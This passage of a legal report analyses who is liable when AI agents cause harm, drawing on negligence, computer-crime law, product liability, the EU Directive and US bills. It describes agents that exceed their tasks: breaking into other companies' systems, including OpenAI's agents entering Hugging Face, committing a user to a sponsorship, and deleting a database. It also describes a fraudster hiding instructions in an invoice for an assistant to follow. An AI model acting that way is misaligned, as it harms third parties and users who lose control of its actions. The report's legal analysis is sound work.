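Z must also show that the harm would not have happened without the alleged carelessness. The agent's reasoning suggests that a more careful prompt from Alice would have changed nothing, because the agent considered her instruction and disregarded it. That helps Alice and directs attention to Y and the developer. But the group warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

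Members disagreed about how serious this problem is. Some thought courts could handle it as they handle other technical disputes. Others thought it nearly impossible for a victim to find the fault, partly because nobody can say how much training data is enough for a given task.

The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to examine how a system works internally. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The inference is sound when a carefully built system would almost never do the same thing. It is therefore stronger for an assistant that hacks a cloud company than for one that misreads a smudged invoice, because even a good assistant will sometimes misread one. But the inference doesn't show which company in the chain was at fault.

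Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would use the log of the interaction between user and agent to find the point where the agent departed from the task it had been given. In Alice's case, that point came when the agent found the document unavailable and broke in instead of waiting.

To be liable in negligence, a defendant must have been able to foresee both some harm to the claimant and the type of harm, such as financial loss, but need not have been able to foresee how the harm would come about. In the group's example, a company can expect its trading agent to lose money through bad trades. If the agent instead causes financial losses by stealing from other people's accounts, the company may still be liable, even though it never imagined the theft.

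Z's case is harder. Some members saw hacking as an abnormal escalation from booking a class. Others replied that everyone knows agents are unpredictable, so whoever gives one a web browser accepts the risk. Taken literally, that reply would make every harm foreseeable, so the test would no longer limit anyone's liability.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties. A developer would now struggle to argue that an intrusion was unforeseeable, though an ordinary user like Alice could still make that argument. Cyprus Mail says claimants will find foreseeability easier to argue if such breaches become more common. But Yao observes that knowing agents in general misbehave helps to establish that somebody owed a duty, not how to divide the fault among several parties.

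### Intervening acts and California's AB 316

A defendant may argue that someone else's later act broke the link between its carelessness and the harm. Courts accept this argument more readily when the later act was a deliberate crime than when it was a careless mistake, but they usually reject it when the defendant should have guarded against that kind of act. In the class-booking case, criminals used the leaked data. Preventing identity theft is one of the main reasons for protecting personal data, so their crime probably wouldn't excuse whoever was responsible for the leak.

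The same reasoning applies to the invoice assistant. A clerk's careless approval is unlikely to excuse a system provider who knew that clerks miss errors. A fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice commits a crime, but the crime is well known, and both the provider and the company should expect it.

California's AB 316, which dates from October 2025, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system's own choice broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The law doesn't create strict liability. Claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants keep their other defences.

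In California, then, Company Y couldn't argue that the agent, rather than Y, hacked Z. It could still use the agent's unexpected choice to argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the hack. AB 316 will therefore make the most difference where the harm was of a familiar kind and the AI's autonomy was the defendant's only excuse.

### Software as an instrument

In law, an *agent* is a person who acts for another person, the *principal*, and can bind the principal in dealings with outsiders. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Unlike a legal agent, software cannot agree to act for a principal, owe the principal loyalty, or be made to pay for exceeding its authority.

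Treating an AI system as its user's instrument makes it harder for the user to avoid responsibility. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic", meaning an act unrelated to the job, but a company can't make that argument about its own instrument.

Contract law works similarly. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a program that acts without human review (an "electronic agent") can form a contract that binds its user. If the invoice assistant orders 500 chairs, the company is probably obligated to buy them.

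Yao describes a case that tests this rule. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

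On the instrument view, Heyneman is probably bound because he set the program to work. Yao would ask whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared with the agent or a step the agent chose without presenting it to him. Yao compares an agent that departs from its task altogether to an employee on a frolic, and would look to strict product liability in that case. Yao's approach is fairer to the user, but the people on the other side of the deal couldn't see the user's instructions.

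The law protects a party who makes a bad deal by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. When computers make the deal, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, a glitch at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He hadn't known of any mistake, so the trades stood. One judge dissented and asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have seen an error.

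The majority's test suits a program that does exactly what its author specified, but not an AI agent, whose programmer may never have considered the deal in question. IMDA's group saw a risk that a company could use the test to disclaim a deal because its agent had behaved unexpectedly. The dissenting judge's test avoids this risk but would make traders less certain that their deals would hold.

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for a chatbot is much simpler. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes how Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in 2022. The chatbot wrongly told him to book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for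 its own statements.

The tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The facts were also easy because the airline had given its own customer wrong information on its own website, so the tribunal didn't have to divide responsibility between the airline and the chatbot's supplier.

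### When the vendor is the agent

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how agency law can apply to a software supplier. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software. He claims the software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. US discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Workday argued that it only supplied software, much as SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores.

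In July 2024, a federal court in California let the claim go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Mobley, employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding which candidates to reject. The theory is consistent with the rule that software can't be a legal agent, because the alleged agent is the company. PYMNTS notes that under this theory the vendor could be directly liable along with the employer.

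In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission counted

When an agent enters someone else's computer, the victim may also turn to computer-crime law. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims with losses of at least $5,000 can sue under it.

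In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered who "accesses" a website when an agent uses it for a customer. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The user's browser carries out the instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

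The user had agreed to the access, but Amazon had refused permission. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity also declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025.

According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the trial court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered users' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, and in March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to stop. An older ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, seemed to support the order. Jones Day (2026) summarise that ruling as holding that a platform can shut out a third party even if users have willingly given that party their passwords.

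On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, and the court regarded the assistant as a tool. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so the user was the one who had accessed the site.

National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* points out that Amazon first had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers. Amazon did not show this, so its refusal to Perplexity didn't matter under this statute. The court therefore did not hold that a user's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. A footnote adds that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service for users, so Amazon's permission may matter again if it brings a claim against its own customers.

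The court was also reluctant to interpret a criminal statute so broadly that it might make people criminals for using an AI browser, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including negligence and other civil wrongs.

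This reasoning is weak because it depends on which computer sent the request. Perplexity's servers determined the steps for reaching the goal the user chose. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own machines, the result might be different, though Amazon would see the same clicks. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes an industry association's complaint that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions.

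The appeals court let the ruling stand on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon amended its claims. On 1 December, the trial judge dismissed some of them but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

### The intent problem

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer had sent them, so OpenAI can't attribute their actions to a user, as Perplexity did. If the agents were OpenAI's instruments, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Cyprus Mail cites law firms that say no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without any human intending it to.

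If US law applied, the class-booking case would fall between the two problems. If the agent ran in Alice's browser, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that Alice, not Company Y, accessed Z's servers. But Alice was asleep and intended nothing. Y might have been reckless about what its agent would do, but on this reasoning it didn't access the servers. Neither party would meet both elements of the offence, so Z would need to rely on negligence.

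One solution is to find the intent in the agent's conduct. Gervais and Nay, whose five factors for treating an AI system's conduct as intentional were described earlier, distinguish whether something is a legal person (*status*) from whether the law can assign its conduct to a legal person (*attribution*). On their view, a court could treat a break-in as intentional and attribute it to the company behind the agent rather than to the agent itself.

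No-fault liability is more convincing for compensation than for punishment. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that a company should be criminally liable whenever its AI system would be guilty if it were a person. One reader replied that if his dog bit somebody, he should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat him as though he had bitten the victim on purpose. Another pointed out that US prosecutors rarely charge a corporation over one ordinary employee's misconduct, so the proposal would treat AI systems more harshly than staff.

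Panellists at the discussion Keith reported also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Some criminal statutes require only recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. A company can be reckless about an agent without intending any particular break-in.

### The suits against OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI, but others have sued. Dickinson Wright describes two cases, neither of which had produced a ruling on liability when the firm wrote in November 2026.

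Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. It argues that OpenAI can't escape the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI responds that it published a technical report, slowed development, and withheld a model on safety grounds. These steps may show that it responded responsibly, but most came after the break-in and provide little evidence of whether it took enough care beforehand.

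LASST faces two obstacles. California's statute generally requires a person to have acted knowingly, which raises the intent problem again. Both laws also generally require a private claimant to have suffered a loss of its own, which may be harder for a campaigning nonprofit to show than for a company that has had to repair the damage from a breach.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, avoids much of this by suing over how OpenAI runs its business. His suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Uthmeier wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, and from offering it to minors in Florida. A claim that a company misled consumers doesn't depend on who accessed a computer or what an agent intended. But such a claim addresses the advertising better than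 the break-ins, and a court might accept that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety but refuse to supervise how it trains models.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would deal with the intent problem through two separate tests, which MeriTalk summarises:

- An *operator* would be liable if it knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
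- A *developer* would be liable if it fails to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was capable of it.

Both could face criminal and civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop them. Neither test requires that anyone intended the break-in.

The summary of the operator test is unclear about whether the agent or the person running it must be reckless. If the agent must be, a court would have to judge the conduct of software, roughly as Gervais and Nay suggest. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley described the bill as making users liable for "reckless deployment", which suggests that the person must be reckless. That reading is easier to apply and fairer to someone like Alice, who knowingly ran an agent but took sensible precautions.

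The developer test is close to negligence, because "had reason to know" covers a developer who should have found out but didn't. Developers that publish the results of hacking tests on their own models would find it hard to deny knowing what those models can do, so most cases would depend on the safeguards. The test sets a low threshold for a crime, because a developer could face prosecution for a careless omission, while an operator would have to be reckless.

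Congress had not passed the bill by early November. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed competition with China.

### Fault or strict liability for deployers

The best argument for strict liability, under which deployers pay however careful they were, is that it would help people like Z's customers, who got nothing from the agent and could do nothing to avoid it. To win a negligence claim, those customers must show which company failed to take reasonable care and how, using evidence that the companies hold. If every company took reasonable care, the customers bear the loss themselves. Under strict liability, they would claim from one company, which could then recover from the others.

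Strict liability also removes an incentive to avoid testing, as another reader of the forum post noted. Under a negligence rule, a company that tests its system and finds a danger creates evidence against itself. Suppose the invoice company measures its clerk's catch rate, finds that it is 40%, and changes nothing. An unpaid supplier's lawyer will use that figure against the company. If the company had to pay either way, it would have good reason to measure.

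Members of IMDA's group objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike and so discourages testing. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a careful company pays the same for each accident but has fewer accidents, and so pays less overall.

The best argument for fault-based liability is that a deployer can't retrain a model, so strict liability may make it pay for a defect that only the developer could fix. The deployer may also be unable to recover the money from a developer with more bargaining power. The harm has no natural limit, because one agent can move through many systems, and a small firm might give up a useful product rather than accept a risk it can't measure. Negligence rulings also show other companies which precautions courts expect. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that this has already improved computer security. He also said that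 US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful.

The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to sales to consumers, capping the amount, or keeping negligence but presuming fault unless the defendant shows that it took care. A presumption would give Z's customers most of what they need, since the companies hold the logs, but the customers would still bear the loss when everyone had been careful. Strict liability seems fairer for an organisation whose agent can enter strangers' systems, because the organisation chose to take a risk that the strangers hadn't agreed to. A fault rule makes more sense for Alice, who has no practical way to supervise her agent at midnight.

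Three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, draw a similar line using medieval English animal law. As Harvard Magazine explains, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them:

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives bad advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
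| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents on their own |

Owners are responsible for Pomeranians and pit bulls, but pit bulls need closer regulation. The law mostly tolerates foxes. The researchers want rules that keep wolves away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds for the harm wolves do. He also wants agents to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and permissions.

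The analogy is useful because it distinguishes a system that is hard to control from one that has no owner. The article blurs this distinction when it presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario. Those agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but OpenAI had trained them, was running them and could pay for the damage. In the researchers' terms, they were closer to a pit bull that had got loose, which still has an owner.

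## Product liability for models and the systems built on them

Under *product liability*, a maker pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. The injured person often doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, as they would in a negligence claim. This lets a victim sue the companies that built the system as well as the deployer, which may be small or uninsured.

Product law protects people much better against physical injury than against financial loss, so this section uses an invented example involving an injured patient. A clinic uses an assistant that reads doctors' handwritten notes and drafts prescriptions. A system provider built the assistant on a developer's language model. One note calls for 1.5 milligrams of a drug, but the assistant drafts a prescription for 15, and the patient who takes it ends up in hospital.

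### Three kinds of defect

A product has a *design defect* if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous. Many US courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, while others consider how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be. *Failure to warn* means the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A *defective component* is a faulty part, often from another supplier, that makes the finished product dangerous.

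The "product" in a design claim could be the model, the application or the configured deployment. If it is the model, the patient would argue that the developer could have trained it to read decimal points better. The evidence might resemble OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra made far fewer unauthorised transactions than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra came later, and the usual test is what the maker could have done when it sold the product.

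A claim about the application is often easier to prove. In the same tests, a written confirmation policy helped Sol almost as much as switching models did, and adding one doesn't require a new model. The clinic's system provider could similarly have compared each dose with the drug's normal range.

The configured deployment, meaning the application with the clinic's own settings and permissions, harmed the patient. But US product liability generally applies to those who sell or distribute products, and the clinic did neither. The clinic's settings matter mainly because the makers can argue that those settings caused the harm.

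In a component claim, the application is the product and the model is one of its parts. The model's developer can warn the system provider that the model drops decimal points, and the provider can warn the clinic, but the patient usually gets no warning from either.

It is less clear whether one wrong dose shows that the assistant is defective. Suppose the staff who used to type prescriptions made 60 dangerous errors in 20,000, and the assistant makes 20. The provider can argue that its product is three times as safe as the typists. The patient can reply that a dose check would have let only two of the assistant's errors through. The patient has the stronger argument under the alternative-design test, because the provider could have sold the assistant with that check.

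### Garcia v. Character Technologies

US product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often refused to treat software or ideas as products. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether an AI application could be treated as one. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that play characters on the app Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

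In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, rather than ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US constitution.

This ruling treats the application as the product, but the line it draws between design and expression is hard to apply to a model's dispositions. A tendency to play along with a suicidal teenager comes from training and design, but it appears only in words. The line is easier to draw for agents, because an action such as deleting a database is not an idea or an expression.

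The judge also let Garcia pursue her claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. Claimants can also sue on grounds that don't depend on whether an AI system is a product. For example, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 for misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety.

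### Component parts and agents that choose other agents

The *component-parts doctrine* protects a supplier from liability when its sound component is used in someone else's dangerous product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

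A developer that only sells access to a sound model is therefore fairly well protected from claims about the clinic's assistant, but it loses some of that protection if its engineers help design the assistant. This gives the developer a reason to withhold that help, even though its engineers may be the people best able to make the assistant safe.

Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that the doctrine assumes a fixed set of parts that somebody chose in advance. But an agent can select other agents while it runs. The clinic's assistant might call another company's agent to check for drug interactions, and that agent might call a third company's agent to convert the units. No person chose this combination, so a court would have to decide whether the system provider had "assembled" a product from parts it never specified.

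The harm can also come from the combination alone, even if each agent works correctly by itself. For instance, one agent might send a dose in milligrams and the next might read it as micrograms. Srinivasan adds that the deployer may not know which agents took part, and that most such systems don't record what the agents passed to each other. She suggests mandatory logs of every handoff, verifiable identities for agents, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless the developer proves otherwise.

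That presumption would help the patient most, because she could sue a company she can identify. It also seems fair when the company let its agent choose partners freely, since the company could have limited the agent to partners it had tested. If the clinic chose the partners, the company should be able to rebut the presumption.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces European rules from 1985 and makes software a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Manufacturers under the directive include the provider of an AI system, a company that puts its own name on someone else's system, and a company that develops a product for its own use. A clinic that built its own assistant could therefore be liable as its manufacturer.

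Open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

The Directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't apply to the content of an e-book, for example. The assistant's maker might argue that a draft prescription is only information, but the patient can reply with good reason that faulty software produced the wrong dose. The maker's argument is stronger when a chatbot gives a reader bad medical advice. Courts have yet to settle when software output counts as only information.

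A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. By the same reasoning, a maker that relies on doctors to catch wrong doses should expect some doctors to be tired. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective, so Astra's results alone wouldn't prove Sol defective.

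If the model is a defective component, the patient can claim her full loss from either the developer or the system provider, and they can then settle their shares between themselves. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or from instructions the system provider gave it.

For agents chosen at run time, much depends on whether the maker authorised or consented to the connection. Neither making a connection technically possible nor failing to forbid it counts as consent by itself. The system provider could argue that it did nothing more. The patient could reply that building a product to seek out and use other agents goes further than allowing a connection. Even if she loses that argument, the assistant itself may be defective, because courts must consider how other products will foreseeably affect it.

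### Updates and substantial modification

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Under the Directive, it can't use this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control, and that control lasts as long as it can supply updates. A developer that hosts its own model can change it at any time, so if an update makes the model start dropping decimal points, the developer can't escape liability by showing that the original version read them correctly.

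A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for that behaviour. It can still argue that no scientific knowledge available at the time could have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could obtain, so this argument is difficult to make about faults that researchers have already described in published work.

A company that makes a *substantial modification* outside the original maker's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. (The EU's AI Act has a related rule on becoming a provider.) If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, the change must meet two conditions:

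- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Changing the layout of the clinic's approval screen would probably meet neither, while connecting the assistant to a pump that doses patients directly would probably meet both.

### Easier proof

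The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, for instance by lacking logs that the law requires, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

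When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the model works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and it would surely dispute that a model has "obviously" malfunctioned when it misreads only one note in 1,000.

Germany has gone further by also letting courts order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A patient who sued only the system provider might therefore obtain the developer's test results. But third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect when they withhold evidence.

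### Harms the Directive covers and leaves out

The Directive compensates only natural persons, so companies can't claim. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover damage to the product itself or to property used only for work. It also excludes *pure economic loss*, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property or data. Privacy breaches and discrimination don't give rise to a claim by themselves. The table applies these limits to several examples, assuming that a defective product caused each harm.

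| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's patient takes ten times the intended dose | Yes | Physical injury |
| An agent deletes a person's only copies of family photos | Yes | Loss of private data |
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database | No | Business data, and the victim is a company |
| The invoice assistant pays the wrong account | No | Only money lost |
| An agent exposes a cloud company's customer documents | No | A leak doesn't destroy data |
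| A credit score costs a borrower a loan | No | Only financial loss |

The Directive therefore does little for victims of agents that work with bank accounts and company databases. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand must also pay for injuries but not for lost money. The paper notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent. Victims can still sue under other laws, such as contract, negligence or data protection law.

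The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the year's incidents with agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over reviving the directive.

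### Which countries have adopted it

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. At least four had done so by early that month. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists laws adopted in Hungary (December 2025), Lithuania (June 2026) and Croatia (July 2026). Germany published its Act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the number and adoption date of the Lithuanian act.

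Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament by late summer and may have passed them since. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress by then. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a company and must rely on the older national rules.

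The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An AI assistant first sold in 2025 stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it, and an update can count as a substantial modification.

National laws will also differ in some respects. Finland and Sweden propose easing the burden of proof even when a claimant's difficulty in proving the case is less than "excessive", and Finland doesn't let makers argue in their defence that science could not have revealed the defect. Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026) describes a UK Law Commission proposal to treat software and AI systems as products, with final recommendations due in late 2027.

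### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 and that it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so it would cover the system provider as well as the company that trained the model. A developer would be liable for harm on any of four grounds:

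- It took too little care over the design. The claimant must usually show a reasonable alternative.
- It took too little care over instructions or warnings.
- The product didn't live up to an express promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, however careful the developer had been.

In the bill, "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer couldn't argue that nobody had designed a harmful tendency. The bill also covers financial and reputational harm, which makes it much broader than the European Directive. But it may not help a company such as PocketOS, because the only private parties it allows to sue are individuals and groups of individuals, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

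A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Using the system as intended would not make it liable as a developer. A deployer may also have to pay whatever the developer would have owed if the developer can't pay or the court can't reach it. If the developer is before the court and can pay, the court must release a deployer that did nothing wrong under the bill.

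The special rule protects the victim when a supplier goes bankrupt or operates from abroad. After paying the victim, the deployer can try to recover the money from the developer, but is unlikely to get much if the developer is bankrupt. The rule is hard on a small clinic, but the clinic, unlike the patient, chose its supplier and could have checked the supplier's finances. Developers also couldn't use contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably.

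When both are at fault, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means that each party owes the whole amount, so a court would have to decide whether Congress meant each party to owe the whole amount or only its own portion.

### Learned intermediaries

US drug makers generally meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor is a *learned intermediary* who understands the drug, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe it. The rule doesn't protect a maker whose warning was inadequate or whose drug was badly designed. Some courts have also refused to apply it where no doctor decides for each patient, as in mass vaccination.

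A model's developer might argue that the deployer plays the same role. That argument fits the clinic fairly well if a doctor reads every draft, but it fits the invoice company badly, because a clerk may know little about how language models fail and the company doesn't look after its suppliers' interests as a doctor looks after a patient's. If the assistant pays invoices without review, no person decides on each payment.

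Even the clinic is an imperfect comparison because the assistant, unlike a drug, influences the judgement that is supposed to check it. The Pakistani trial suggests that even doctors trained in AI can be misled in this way.

Some US courts apply a related rule to suppliers of industrial materials, who may rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass on warnings if that reliance is reasonable. This rule fits deployers better because it doesn't require a professional judgement in each case. But it covers only warnings, and a developer that knows its customers ignore its warnings can't reasonably rely on them to pass those warnings on.

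### The same wrong dose under two configurations

Suppose the system provider's instructions warn that the model sometimes misses decimal points and require a doctor to approve every prescription. In the first version, the clinic follows the instructions, but the doctor doesn't notice the wrong dose. In the second, the clinic lets the assistant send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy to save time, even though the instructions forbid this.

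| | Clinic follows the instructions | Clinic widens the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | The provider pays if the assistant is defective, and the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what it owes the patient | The provider may still pay if the misuse was foreseeable; the clinic may count as a manufacturer |
| Existing US product law | The warning to the doctor may defeat a warning claim but not a design claim | The provider will blame the clinic's change, with less success if it was foreseeable |
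| AI LEAD Act | The clinic pays only if the developer can't | The clinic is liable as a developer if it modified or intentionally misused the system |

In the first version, the patient's best argument is that the provider should have included a dose check. The model's developer could use the same argument in its defence, saying the defect lay in the assistant's design. The clinic could still be liable in negligence for the doctor's mistake.

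The outcome in the second version depends on how the clinic widened the permissions. If the provider had included a switch for turning off approval, it would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen the change, because makers know from coding agents that customers often turn such checks off. The change might then not count as a substantial modification under either the Directive or the bill, which excludes changes that the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated. The clinic would be more exposed if its engineers had written software to get round a lock.

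The clinic could have to pay even if there was a switch, because it knowingly used the product in a way the instructions forbade. The Directive has no separate rule for intentional misuse, so the patient would need another basis for suing the clinic, such as negligence.

If the clinic did become a manufacturer under the Directive, it could try to prove that the defect lay in a part it hadn't changed, because the model misread the note and the clinic never changed the model. The patient would reply that the relevant defect was the missing approval step, which the clinic had removed.

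The clinic could also argue that a doctor would have missed the error anyway. If doctors catch 90% of such errors, requiring a doctor's approval would probably have prevented the patient's injury, so removing that step was probably a cause of it. If they catch only 40%, removing the step probably made no difference in her case, and her claim against the clinic could fail if she must prove causation on the balance of probabilities. She would then do better to sue the provider for designing a product that relied on such a weak check.

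## Regulatory duties assigned by role

The clinic's patient can sue only after the wrong dose has put her in hospital, but regulation requires each party to take certain precautions whether or not anyone gets hurt. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the most detailed rules of this kind. It gives different duties to the developer of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system for a risky use, and the deployer that uses the system.

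A hypothetical AI recruitment agent shows how the roles relate. A developer trains a general language model. A software firm uses the model to build an agent that reads job applications, ranks them and drafts replies. An employer uses the agent to fill customer-support jobs and later finds other uses for it.

### The model's developer

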